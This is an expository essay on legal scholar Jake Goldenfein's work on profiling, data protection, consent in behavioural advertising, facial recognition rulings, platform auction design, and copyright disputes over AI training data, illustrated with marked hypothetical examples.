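# Jake Goldenfein on law, political economy and the regulation of AI systems

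## Who Goldenfein is and how law has answered profiling

Jake Goldenfein is a law and technology scholar and associate professor at Melbourne Law School. He is also a chief investigator in the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. Before joining Melbourne, he was a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech in New York. According to his Melbourne Law School staff page, his current work explores "the ways law constructs the data economy".

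Throughout his writing, Goldenfein asks what law should protect about people when machines classify them. He gave his first long answer in *Monitoring Laws* (2019), a history of government profiling. In *Book Announcement*, which introduced the book to fellow internet researchers, he wrote that privacy and data protection law treat individuals as defining their own selfhood, while profiling systems interpret people "not as individuals but rather as patterns of behavior". He thinks this mismatch explains why lawmakers have struggled to regulate profiling.

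Profiling means using recorded data to classify a person or predict what they will do. A detective who sorts convicts' portraits into types is profiling, and so is an office that uses software to give each bail applicant a risk score. Data protection law governs how personal data is collected and processed, and its best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The data subject is the person the data is about, who holds rights under that law. "Legal subject" is a wider term for the kind of person a law assumes, including the capacities and interests it ascribes to them. Contract law, for instance, assumes an adult who can understand a bargain and keep it.

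Goldenfein's later work also belongs to law and political economy, the scholarship on how law creates markets and distributes power within them. *Monitoring Laws* is mostly about the state and starts with the camera.

### Police photographs and stigma

The British Parliament passed the Habitual Criminals Act in 1869 and replaced it two years later with the Prevention of Crimes Act, giving the police a photographic register of what Victorians called the "dangerous classes". The register was meant to catch repeat offenders who told a judge that this was their first offence. In *Police Photography and Privacy*, an article from his doctoral years, Goldenfein (2013) recounts how it became too large for the police to use effectively. By 1873 it held more than 43,000 images but had helped to identify only a handful of people. The French police official Alphonse Bertillon solved the problem by measuring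 fixed parts of the adult body and filing each portrait by those measurements. Goldenfein considers this the first system to reduce images and their subjects to data for identification.

The state could now identify prisoners, and some scientists hoped it could also learn what criminals were like. In 1877 Francis Galton, the founder of British eugenics, photographed many convicts' portraits onto a single plate to bring out the criminal type. The experiment failed because the supposed marks of criminality disappeared when the portraits were combined.

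The register harmed the people listed in it by letting officials identify them and by making them look like criminals to anyone who saw the file. Regulations under the Penal Servitude Act 1891 gave some early protection by barring officials from photographing untried prisoners and requiring them to destroy any photographs and measurements after an acquittal.

Privacy law took much longer to help. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private life, and in 1973 a woman invoked it after police arrested her at a protest against apartheid, photographed her against her will and told her they would keep the pictures. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected hers because the police had not entered her home, she had joined a public event by choice, and nobody had published the photographs. Those reasons would suit a complaint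 against a newspaper, but they don't address the harm of a police file, which can mark someone as a suspect even if it stays closed for years.

In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that police could not indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted, and it named stigma as a particular concern. The judges did not apply the usual test of whether the applicants had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". An English court extended the ruling to custody photographs in 2012. A year later the Court of Appeal found for John Catt, an elderly protester whose attendance at demonstrations police had logged in a database of "domestic extremism", though it accepted that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy there. The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2015, but the European Court found in Catt's favour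 in 2019. Goldenfein concludes in the book's third chapter, *Images and Biometrics*, that privacy law can address government profiling only once judges abandon the expectation test and look at how officials identify people, process their data and build it into a system.

Australian protesters fared worse. Police recorded more than three hours of video at a 2010 climate rally outside the Hazelwood power station in Victoria, though they arrested nobody. Lisa Caripis, who appeared in the video, asked for the footage to be destroyed. A tribunal found no breach of privacy, partly because police had not recorded her name. It also rejected her data protection argument, because Victorian law required destruction only once the police no longer needed the material "for any purpose", and the tribunal accepted intelligence and planning as purposes. Goldenfein still suggested in 2013 that data protection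 might suit police archives better than privacy law does, but he had become more doubtful by the time of the book.

### Secret dossiers and the right to see one's file

Police usually added a person's photograph to the register after an arrest, but political police in the nineteenth century collected information on people who had no record. Goldenfein describes in the chapter *Dossiers, Behavioural Data, and Secret Speculation* how agents gathered details, some of them trivial, from many sources to predict what a person would do next, and justified the work by the threat of political violence. He traces much of today's intelligence surveillance to this practice. Because the agents worked in secret, the public worried most that the files were wrong, and that worry shaped later laws.

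Those laws arrived once governments had computers. From the 1960s, people feared that official data collections could become new intelligence systems, and legislators responded with data protection statutes. People could now ask to see the information an organisation held about them, including state files that had been secret, and demand that it correct errors.

The best-known justification for these rights comes from a German case. The West German government planned a full census for 1983, under a statute that let officials use the answers to correct local population registers. Citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which on 15 December 1983 allowed the census but struck down the matching with the registers. The court based a right to informational self-determination on the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. This is in essence a right to decide how one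 is represented to others in data. The judges reasoned that automated processing had left no personal detail trivial, since anyone could combine it with others into a profile.

Goldenfein's chapter on these rights, *Data Subject Rights and the Importance of Access*, identifies the premise behind them, that a person's self-image should mainly determine their identity. Access rights are older than the judgment, so the doctrine is better read as a defence of them than as their source. But the premise fits them well, because someone who reads their file and corrects it is insisting on their own account of who they are. Goldenfein argues that this approach "loses traction" as profiling grows more sophisticated.

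### Why correcting a record leaves the inference standing

The next stage was statistical. Goldenfein's chapter *Automation, Actuarial Identity, and Law Enforcement Informatics* traces pattern-matching software from nineteenth-century statistics through supermarket management and the military planning of the Vietnam War to predictive policing and criminal risk assessment. Private companies typically build the tools. He argues that with these tools, statistics became the main way states know individuals.

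A score differs in kind from a file because most of the information used to produce it is about other people. In an invented example, a bail office scores each defendant by the share of similar past defendants who missed a hearing, and recommends detention for scores above 25 per cent. Dana's file lists three earlier arrests. Of 200 past defendants with Dana's age, work history and three arrests, 90 missed a hearing, so Dana scores 45 per cent. But Dana had only one earlier arrest. Dana asks to see the file, finds the error and gets the office to correct it. The software now compares Dana with 400 past defendants who had one arrest. Of those, 120 missed a hearing, so Dana's new score is 30 per cent and the office still recommends detention.

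Every entry about Dana is now true. The correction was worth making because it cut the score by a third, which would have changed the outcome under a 35 per cent limit. But it only moved Dana from one comparison group to another. The 30 per cent score is based on how 400 strangers behaved. Dana has no right to inspect their records, which may contain no mistakes. Dana may be just like the 280 who turned up, but can't show this by correcting more entries.

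In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, the legal scholar Katrina Geddes describes the same displacement in criminal courts. When judges rely on algorithms, a defendant's reasons for staying out of trouble matter less than the features the defendant shares with past reoffenders.

Lawmakers have tried to regulate decisions based on profiling as well as the data used to make them. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, Goldenfein (2019) lists gaps in this protection. Explicit consent, a contract or an authorising statute can each lift it. Having a human decision-maker anywhere in the process may also lift it, even though such people rarely contest what the software recommends.

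Other reformers want the calculation itself to be fairer and easier to explain. Goldenfein thinks improving automated decisions is "critically important", but he sees a risk in stopping there, because developers fix each bias that is exposed and the improved product then spreads further. In the chapter *Algorithmic Accountability and the Statistical Legal Subject*, he adds that lawyers may end up letting data scientists and their corporate backers decide what counts as a fair calculation and what counts as an explanation. In the bail example, Dana would still be judged by the 400 even if the model were perfectly fair and fully explained.

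### Computer vision and the "world state"

Computer vision, the automated analysis of images, is the last stage in the history. Goldenfein's computer vision article starts from the premise that these systems measure rather than see. They use the pixel values in an image, *x*, to infer the "world state", *w*, the textbook term for whatever was true of the scene. A photograph flattens three dimensions into two, so several different scenes could have produced the same *x*. The software therefore estimates how probable each candidate *w* is given the measurements, Pr(*w* | *x*). In a picture of a street, *w* might be "a car is present". In a picture of a face, developers have tried "extroverted", "gay" and "likely to commit a crime".

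Engineers once chose by hand which features of an image to measure, such as the distances between points on a face. In deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, training selects the features, and people often cannot interpret them. Goldenfein relies on two studies. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang (2016) trained a classifier on 1,856 identity photographs, about half of them showing people with a criminal conviction. They reported a statistical difference between the groups that people could not detect by eye or simple measurement. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) used a network that turned each of 14,438 facial images into 4,096 scores, and concluded that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Galton had looked for a visible type and failed to find one, but these later researchers say that the type exists and only a computer can detect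 it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov disputed the science, replying that deep learning cannot extract information that isn't there. Goldenfein acknowledges such challenges but sets aside the question of accuracy, because he expects agencies to fund and use these tools whether or not they work. His precedent is phrenology, the reading of character from the skull. The criminologist Nicole Rafter showed that it transformed thinking about crime and punishment despite being wrong. Goldenfein's prediction about institutions is plausible, but he says little in the article about the most obvious legal complaint against a classifier that does not work, which is that an official relied on bad evidence.

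Goldenfein is concerned with what happens to people's own accounts of themselves when they are profiled. A credit score represents a person, who can object that it is inaccurate. Developers who say they have revealed a hidden truth about someone leave no room for that objection, because they treat the person's own account as weaker evidence than the image data. Rights of access and correction address misrepresentation, but these developers deny that they are representing anything.

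In *Monitoring Laws*, the "world state" becomes a metaphor, which the opening chapter defines as the process that translates the world and the people in it into computational form. The publisher's description uses the same phrase for the result, a world where automated classifications change what physically happens to people. The two senses connect when, for example, a border guard acts on a program's guess that a traveller is lying, because the guess then affects what happens to the traveller.

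### What the book asks of law

Goldenfein wants law to prevent computational profiling from being the final judgment on a person, though he does not propose banning it outright. In the chapter *Person, Place, and Contest in the World State*, he argues for "contestation by design", or building systems so that people can challenge how the software interprets them. He would also add friction and boundaries between contexts, to limit both where information flows and how a system's design steers behaviour. He also sketches a "composite" legal person, a legal identity that would act as an interface between a human being and the computational world. The closing chapter, *Law and Legal Automation in the World State*, extends the idea to whole digital environments, which he suggests treating as emerging jurisdictions where law takes a different form.

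The most concrete version comes from the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, whose proposal Goldenfein endorses in the computer vision article. She would require companies and governments that rely on machine learning to explore alternative ways of modelling the same person. Dana's bail office would have to build a second model from different measurements. If the first gave 30 per cent and the second 15, nobody could present either number as the truth about Dana. But somebody would still have to decide about bail, and the proposal includes no rule for choosing between the models. In the chapter on accountability, Goldenfein also warns against handing legal concepts to data scientists, yet his own remedies are largely technical systems that someone with their skills would have to build.

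The three endorsements printed with the book, by the media scholar Mark Andrejevic and the legal scholars Fleur Johns and Dan Hunter, do not address these difficulties. All three accept the book's history of profiling and its call for new legal thinking. Andrejevic, whose work on neuromarketing Goldenfein draws on, gives the strongest praise, crediting the book with the conceptual and historical resources for a new regulatory regime. Goldenfein was more guarded that year about Hildebrandt's proposal, writing that what such an intervention would look like "requires more legal, conceptual, and technical thinking".

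## Why consent and data rights leave profiling largely untouched

Companies that profile their customers usually ask for consent, unlike the police in *Monitoring Laws*, who opened files without asking. The customer's consent helps make the profiling lawful. *Managed Sovereigns* (2023), by Goldenfein and Lee McGuigan, a media scholar at the University of North Carolina, examines this consent in behavioural advertising, where ads are chosen for each person from data about their past and predicted behaviour. Goldenfein and McGuigan argue that this business depends on two incompatible pictures of the same person, and that legal rules help companies use both.

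### From consumer to user

The argument starts with how regulators view someone opening an account and accepting a platform's terms. They treat this as a trade between the company and a rational consumer who has weighed the personal data they give up against the service and "relevant" advertisements they get. Regulators consider the trade fair if the company disclosed its data practices and the consumer could give meaningful consent.

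Inside the platform, the same person becomes what Goldenfein and McGuigan call a "user". The company's software uses past clicks, and the behaviour of people who seem similar, to estimate how likely the user is to respond to a given advertisement at a given moment. It then adjusts the advertisements, offers and prices the user sees. Users' own descriptions of themselves hardly matter. If the software classes a woman of 60 as a man of 30 but still predicts her purchases well, the company has little reason to fix the label.

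Advertisers have long described consumers as rational to the regulators who might restrict them and as malleable to the clients who paid them. In 1971 a vice president of the agency J. Walter Thompson told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, that "consumers are not sheep". The same agency had employed John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourist psychology, for decades, and he taught advertisers that they could predict and manage consumers scientifically.

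Regulators can act against a company that gets consent by misleading people, but they have much less power over what it does with the user afterwards. Goldenfein and McGuigan conclude that consent rules lend legitimacy to everything that follows. They connect this to consumer sovereignty, the idea that consumers' choices, rather than political decisions, should direct production. If consumers have freely accepted profiling, a government has less reason to decide how much of it to allow. They compare the user to Marx's wage labourer, who freely signs a contract and then has to take orders.

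That conclusion is the hardest step to prove. Goldenfein and McGuigan show that the rules suit the business well, but not that legislators would have restricted it more without consent rules. They do not allege a conspiracy or try to trace how ideas about consumers passed between advertising and law.

### Three legal subjects

In the American system of notice and choice, a company discloses its data practices and the consumer's agreement makes them lawful. The law models the consumer on the rational chooser of economics, who sets their own goals and ranks their preferences consistently, so that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The FTC protects consumers by acting against companies that break their own privacy policies. But a company that openly discloses intrusive profiling, and then does it, has not broken its policy.

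The model also depends on consumers' preferences being their own. Economists measure the gain from a purchase by how much more than the price the buyer was willing to pay, and Goldenfein and McGuigan argue that this measure becomes incoherent once someone else has shaped the preference. In a hypothetical example, Sam would pay up to $30 for a pair of shoes. After a month of targeted advertisements, Sam would pay up to $80 and buys them for $60. Sam has gained $20 by the later valuation but lost $30 by the earlier one, and the purchase gives no basis for choosing between them.

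European data protection law assumes a data subject who defines their own identity, in line with the German doctrine of informational self-determination. Data subjects keep their rights of access and correction after they sign up, and can sometimes have their data deleted or moved. Goldenfein had already argued that such rights don't reach the inferences a company draws. He and McGuigan add that exercising these rights can help advertisers. A user who corrects a list of their interests may be supplying labels that are meaningless to the software, or may be making themselves a better-described product for advertisers to buy.

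Consumer protection law increasingly assumes that people have bounded rationality, meaning that time, information, mental capacity and the way choices are presented limit their decisions. It requires clear information and prohibits deception for most adults, and can also restrict certain contracts or advertising, for example for gambling, to protect people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or hardship. Goldenfein and McGuigan consider this a more nuanced account of behaviour than the rational chooser, but they also think it serves platforms well because regulators can fix the consent screen without changing the business model.

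### The Android location case

Their example is an Australian case about two settings on Android phones in 2017 and 2018. "Location History" was off by default and "Web & App Activity" was on, according to Clayton Utz's *Google judgment*. The screens suggested that Google would not keep location data while Location History was off, but the other setting let Google keep it. To stop this, users also had to find Web & App Activity and choose "Don't save", according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Federal Court rules Google has misled users on personal location data*.

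Google argued that it had made this clear to people setting up an account. They could accept or decline its "Privacy and Terms", or press "More Options" to reach switches for each kind of data collection, with warnings beside them. Justice Thomas Thawley found the warnings less clear than Google claimed, according to InDaily Queensland's *‘World first’: Federal Court blow for Google on data use* (2021). Only some users would have understood the settings correctly.

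The judge also heard from experts in behavioural economics, who described how biases and mental shortcuts would affect the way people navigated the settings. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the court continued to accept such evidence. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which brought the case, did not prove all of its allegations. But the court found that Google had misled some users and later ordered it to pay A$60 million in penalties, the ACCC reported.

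Goldenfein and McGuigan regard the ruling as a real advance, because the court recognised that the way a company presents information can mislead people even when the information is available. But they think it protects only the consumer. The result was a less misleading settings page, and Google remained free to profile and target people with whatever data they agreed to share.

This division between consumer and user is a little too sharp. Someone who understands the page and turns off both settings keeps their location out of the profile, so they gain something as a user too. But the ACCC's next case against Google, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2022), also concerned a consent screen. The Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a notification had adequately told account holders that Google wanted to combine more of their personal data. The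 ACCC lost, and the case left open whether Google should be allowed to build such profiles at all.

### Objections to the argument

People are only boundedly rational, in that they choose with limited time and information. Defenders of behavioural advertising can accept this and might say that consumer law deals with companies that take unfair advantage of it. Goldenfein and McGuigan reply that platforms set many of the limits. A company decides how many screens a person must get through to refuse tracking, and it can keep changing what users see until more of them respond.

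People cannot agree carefully to something the company has not described. Protecting the sign-up is therefore not enough, even if, as a behavioural economist might say, people think carefully when they sign up and intuitively afterwards. Goldenfein and McGuigan write that no existing privacy policy explains how a platform turns people into "predictable bundles of propensities", and that no settings page lets users choose how intensely the platform manages their behaviour. They cite no survey of policies to support this. They also argue that even informed consent would not show that the arrangement leaves people better off.

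Behavioural advertising may also work less well than its sellers claim. Goldenfein and McGuigan concede this, and note that many advertising professionals still combine algorithmic profiles with older demographic categories. They answer that the business is enormously profitable anyway, because advertisers believe more data gives them more influence. This explains why companies keep collecting data, but it gives less support to the claim that they exploit users' weaknesses. If a company cannot steer people, it does them a different and probably smaller harm by watching them.

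The article concludes that consumer welfare cannot capture the harm of targeted advertising. Some economists do measure the harm that way. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) models a platform whose users learn from advertisements how much they value a product. Rational users interpret the advertisements correctly, while naive users overestimate how informative they are. Welfare is lower when the platform earns its money from advertising rather than subscriptions, partly because it then targets naive users intensely.

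At least some of the harm can therefore be counted. But the model avoids Sam's problem by assuming that each user has a true valuation to learn, so a naive user's mistake counts as a loss. It does not account for advertising that changes what people want.

### Rules that reach inside platforms

The claim that law mostly protects people at the moment they agree to terms fits American and Australian consumer law better than recent European law. Goldenfein and McGuigan mention one early exception. In 2019 the German competition authority barred Facebook from requiring people to let it combine data from its other services, such as WhatsApp and Instagram, as a condition of using its social network. They point out that even this decision was about what people agreed to when they signed up.

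The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by banning platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. Platforms also may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they are reasonably certain are children. Both bans apply even if the user consents. The largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling.

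Enforcement has only partly followed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a lasting way to choose a feed without profiling, which again left the decision with the user. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part for a failure of disclosure, because its public archive of advertisements was inadequate. The Commission came closer to addressing how platforms steer people in February 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations made the app addictive, in breach of the Act.

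European regulators can therefore restrict what platforms do to users after they sign up, which one would not expect from Goldenfein and McGuigan's argument. But most behavioural advertising to adults is lawful in Europe with their consent, so the core of the platforms' business still depends on the agreement Goldenfein and McGuigan describe.

### Faces as machine input

Platforms usually show people a consent screen before profiling them, but many people whose faces are used in facial recognition systems never see one. Goldenfein considers their situation in the book chapter *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* (2024), where he argues that privacy law handles these systems badly because it treats an online photograph as a picture for people to look at. He thinks the photograph is better understood as an operational image, an image used as input to a machine process.

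He takes an example from Andrejevic and Zala Volcic, another media scholar. A shop's camera captures a face, software matches it to a watch list, and the system calls security and locks the doors. Nobody has to look at a picture. Photographs also become operational when companies and researchers collect them to train and test the software.

Under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only after "specific technical processing" that allows someone to identify a person uniquely. Technical specialists would count every photograph of a face as a biometric sample, since readily available software can extract facial measurements from it at any time. The legal distinction made more sense when officials had to take a person's fingerprints or DNA to enter that person in a system. Illinois law draws a similar line. It excludes photographs but protects facial measurements, even if the company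 does not know whose they are. TikTok settled a claim under that law for $92 million, although it had argued that its data was anonymous.

Goldenfein accepts that privacy law works as intended when someone uses facial recognition to identify a person. In 2020, for instance, English judges ruled against South Wales Police because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. He sees the main gap earlier in the supply chain, when image datasets are made. One dataset, Brainwash, came from a webcam filming customers in a café, and another came from cameras in a university office window that photographed students walking between classes. The makers of these datasets often do no facial recognition themselves, and they typically argue that images without names are not personal information.

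Clearview AI attracted regulators' attention because it does every step itself, collecting about 1.5 billion online images a month, computing a searchable code for each face, and selling the search service to police and, more recently, to private customers. French and Australian regulators ruled against it partly because people who post photographs would not reasonably expect this use. Goldenfein calls that reasoning a "flimsy hook", because people may come to expect scraping as it becomes more common, and they would then lose the protection. The EU's AI Act bans untargeted scraping to build facial recognition databases, but he expects the ban to miss businesses that only assemble image datasets.

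One Australian decision came close to Goldenfein's own view of images. The convenience chain 7-Eleven collected customer feedback on in-store tablets that scanned people's faces to estimate their age and gender and to catch anyone who answered twice within 24 hours. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, decided that even the raw images were biometric information, because the company had collected them for biometric identification. Goldenfein called the decision an outlier that showed confusion more than a considered position, and wrote that the regulator had not repeated it.

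### The Bunnings ruling

An Australian tribunal has since adopted the same reasoning. Bunnings, the country's largest hardware retailer, used facial recognition in more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, estimated that it scanned hundreds of thousands of people. The software turned each face into a string of numbers, called a vector, and compared it with the vectors of a few hundred people whom Bunnings associated with violence or crime. An employee checked the images if there was a match. Otherwise the software deleted the data, on average within 4.17 milliseconds, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

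Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled in 2024 that Bunnings had breached the Privacy Act, and the company asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review her decision. Bunnings argued that the vector its software made from a face was not biometric data. The tribunal disagreed on 4 February 2026. It treated the cameras and software as one system and held that a company collects biometric information when it turns a face into a vector, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained. It also held that an image of a face is biometric information if a company collects it for biometric identification, however briefly it keeps the image.

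In Australia, the legal status of a photograph can now depend on what a machine will do with it, much as Goldenfein's theory suggests it should. But Bunnings won on the main question, whether it needed shoppers' consent. A company can collect sensitive information without consent if it suspects unlawful activity or serious misconduct and reasonably believes the collection is necessary to respond. The Commissioner argued that "necessary" meant essential. The tribunal accepted a weaker meaning, more than helpful but less than indispensable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*. It found that the system was suitable and proportionate, and that Bunnings had no comparable alternative.

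The tribunal did agree with the Commissioner that Bunnings had failed to tell customers properly about its facial recognition system. Early signs mentioned only "video surveillance", and later ones said this "may include facial recognition", without explaining how the system worked or what could happen to a shopper.

The case supports Goldenfein's view that privacy law can deal with facial recognition where a company uses it on people. It did not test his claim about supply chains, because the dispute was not about the photographs used to develop Hitachi's software. The case also shows that a better legal account of images may not restrict much. The tribunal accepted that the scanning was a significant intrusion on privacy but allowed it because of the violence and theft in the stores. The scanning's lawfulness did not depend on consent, so the argument of *Managed Sovereigns* cannot explain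 the outcome.

The Commissioner did not appeal, though the OAIC told retailers to treat the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would bring facial recognition to most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027 (Information Age, *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia*, 2026). The tribunal is also reviewing a 2025 determination against Kmart over its use of facial recognition, and the OAIC (2026) expects hearings in early 2027.

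## How companies gain power over markets and training data

Advertisers often have to bid to reach a profiled user, in an automated auction that takes a fraction of a second while the page loads. The platform that runs the auction sets the rules for who wins and what they pay. Goldenfein studied these rules with McGuigan and Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar then at Columbia University. Their paper *Design choices* (2021) traces the rules to mechanism design, the branch of economics in which economists choose an outcome first and then write market rules to produce it.

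Most economists start with an existing market and try to predict what will happen in it. A mechanism designer starts with a goal, such as the greatest total benefit or the highest revenue, and works backwards to the rules. But the designer doesn't know what the participants want. A seller may hope to find the buyer who values an item most, for example, but buyers have good reason to understate what they would pay when asked. The designer therefore looks for rules under which people do best by telling the truth.

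### An auction with two bidders

The economist William Vickrey found such a rule. Each buyer makes a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a search platform sells one advertising space on its own results page. The space is worth $10 to a hotel and $6 to a travel agent, and both bid those amounts. The hotel wins and pays $6, a gain of $4. It could not have gained more by lying. A bid of $7 would have won at the same price, and a bid of $5 would have lost. Bidding more than $10 would only have created a risk of paying more than the space was worth to the hotel.

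If the platform sets a reserve price of $9, the lowest price it will accept, the hotel still wins but pays $9 and comes out only $1 ahead. The same advertiser gets the same space, so the reserve has only moved $3 from the hotel to the platform. If the platform had set the reserve at $11, the space would have gone unsold, and both the hotel and the platform would have lost out.

To profit from a reserve price, the platform needs a good idea of what the hotel would pay. Someone holding a single auction has to guess, but a platform that has seen the hotel bid truthfully in thousands of earlier auctions can make a close estimate. Honest bidding is therefore the hotel's best strategy in a single auction, but over many auctions the platform can use those bids to decide how much to charge.

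Viljoen and colleagues suspect that Google has learned to set reserve prices between the two highest bids. They cite a 2020 paper by Fiona Scott Morton and David Dinielli, which reported evidence that buyers in most Google search auctions pay the reserve price. A lack of competition could also explain this, because an auction with only one serious bidder would end at the reserve price too. In both cases, the buyer pays Google's minimum rather than a price set by a rival bidder.

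### When a platform chooses both the goal and the rules

Economists have defended mechanism design by arguing that people make their own choices, using information only they have, and that good rules turn those choices into a result that benefits everyone. Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan argue that platforms rely on the prestige of this defence without meeting its conditions. Platforms infer what people want from their past behaviour and keep adjusting the rules to see what works. Some give up short-term revenue to get better data. A Facebook researcher said of the company's advertising system that "we don't always have good theoretical bases" for what it tries, but that trying things is easy.

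The platform may also have interests on several sides of the market. In display advertising, Google has represented buyers and sellers while running the auctions between them. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber let drivers choose when to work, which allows the companies to treat them as independent contractors and avoid the cost of employing them. But the companies still need drivers in particular places at particular times. Research that Viljoen and colleagues cite suggests that surge prices are based more on predictions than on current demand, and are meant to move drivers. Drivers choose freely among options arranged by a company that knows much more about the market than they do.

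They conclude that a private platform that picks both the goal and the rules runs a management system that resembles a market, rather than a market in the usual sense. The platform takes more of the value that participants create and leaves them with more of the costs.

Eric Maskin argued when he accepted the Nobel Prize for his work on mechanism design that the same methods can serve public goals. For example, a government deciding whether to build a bridge doesn't know how much each citizen would value it, and a well-designed mechanism can help it find out. Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan consider the possibility that platforms have corrupted a promising policy tool, but they give more weight to the explanation that the discipline contained this contradiction from the start. They draw on the historians Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, who argue that telecommunications companies lobbied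 for favourable rules when the US government auctioned radio spectrum in 1994.

The evidence in the article fits the first explanation at least as well. Economists have long studied auctions designed to maximise the seller's revenue, so the theory already allows for a self-interested designer. Facebook also prices advertisements with a version of Vickrey's auction that charges each bidder for the loss it causes the others. Economists admire this format for its social benefits, but Viljoen and colleagues object to how Facebook uses it. They seem to object mainly to who controls the goal and the data. A public agency could use the same auction and avoid most of that criticism, provided it kept the bidders from writing the rules.

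### Two names for the same material

Google can set the rules of its own auctions, but AI companies have less control over the market for training datasets because media companies and courts also influence it. These datasets are collections of text, images, sound or code from which AI models learn statistical patterns. Goldenfein examines the market for them in *Data or content?*, a 2025 essay in the journal *Platforms and Society*.

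Media companies call the material in training datasets "content". Copyright law governs content, so an AI company would need a licence to train on it. AI companies prefer to call it "data", which would put it under loosely enforced data protection law and let them keep their datasets as trade secrets. The choice of word matters because copyright protects the way an author expresses something but not facts, so a company that takes only facts about how people write has taken nothing the author owns.

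Goldenfein illustrates the dispute with three American lawsuits. In *Tremblay v OpenAI*, which authors brought, the judge treated copying as unlawful only if the output was substantially similar to the original book. On that approach, a model that extracts statistics from books without reproducing them would not infringe. Major record labels accused the music generator Udio of copying their recordings to train its model. Udio replied that the labels were trying to own musical style, and that its model stored information about styles rather than the recordings themselves. In *Zhang v Google*, artists alleged that Google's image generator took in the protected expression from every training picture. Google said training only taught the model to recognise the typical features of people, places and things.

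Goldenfein thinks two descriptions of AI training on music are both true. The developer copies a whole song, which to a listener is a piece of expression, and the training software uses the same file to measure how sounds tend to go together. This extends his account of photographs as operational images, which machines process and people may never look at. If both descriptions are accurate, a judge cannot choose between them by examining the training process more closely. Goldenfein argues that the copyright dispute stands in for a dispute over which industry may profit from the material.

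Internet and media companies also fought in the 1990s and 2000s, when young internet companies such as Google called for a "digital commons" to loosen media companies' control of culture. Scholars including Lawrence Lessig and Yochai Benkler supported the idea. The internet companies then built closed businesses on the material that passed through their platforms, and critics began demanding a commons to open up those platforms.

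Secrecy adds to AI companies' power because an author who cannot see a dataset will struggle to prove what is in it. In the *Stanford Law Review*, Solow-Niederman (2026) treats companies' ability to avoid disclosure and oversight of training data as a sign that something has gone "seriously awry with how law constrains power".

### What training data sells for

Companies have been buying and selling training data while the courts decide its legal status. Goldenfein reports that AI companies spent more than $350 million on confirmed deals with news organisations and other publishers in 2023 and 2024. In the same period, Reddit made deals for access to its users' comments at around $60 million a year. Photobucket, a nearly defunct photo-hosting site, said it was negotiating prices of 5 cents to $1 an image. Text sold for about a tenth of a cent a word, though some sellers claimed to charge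 more.

At that rate, the owner of an 80,000-word book would earn $80 each time they licensed it. An author who makes $2 per copy would earn more by selling 41 copies. But a publisher with 10,000 such books could collect $800,000 from a single deal.

Goldenfein suggests that for some owners, media is already worth more as data than as content. This depends heavily on the size of the collection, as the book example shows. Photobucket can sell an archive that few people still look at, and Reddit can sell comments its users wrote for free. Academic publishers have asked authors to amend old contracts so the publishers can license the books for training. In each case, the business that controls the collection negotiates, and the people who made the material may have little say.

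### What American courts have decided

Most of the American cases depend on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges ask, among other things, whether the new use is "transformative", meaning it has a different purpose from the original, and whether it harms the original's market.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but suggested that AI products could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if those books did not copy theirs. Both judges based their rulings only on the evidence before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*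 explained.

Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. *The Justice Department Says Congress Should Decide AI Copyright. It’s Already Deciding* (Walter, 2026) describes this as the largest publicly reported copyright recovery in history. The settlement covered roughly half a million books at about $3,000 each, more than 37 times the $80 a licence would have brought at Goldenfein's rate. But the payment was for piracy and did not set a price for training. Judge Alsup's ruling would still favour a company that buys its books legally.

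The Udio case went as Goldenfein's essay would lead one to expect. Universal settled in October 2025 and Warner in November, and both agreed to license music for a new Udio service. The companies divided up the business without needing a court to decide whether Udio had taken songs or information about songs.

The first appeals ruling was less favourable to AI developers. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, whose editors summarise the points of law in each judgment in short headnotes. Ross Intelligence used headnotes to train a competing search engine and shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of Thomson Reuters' lawsuit. The Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence on 29 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) called the decision the first of its kind by a US appeals court.

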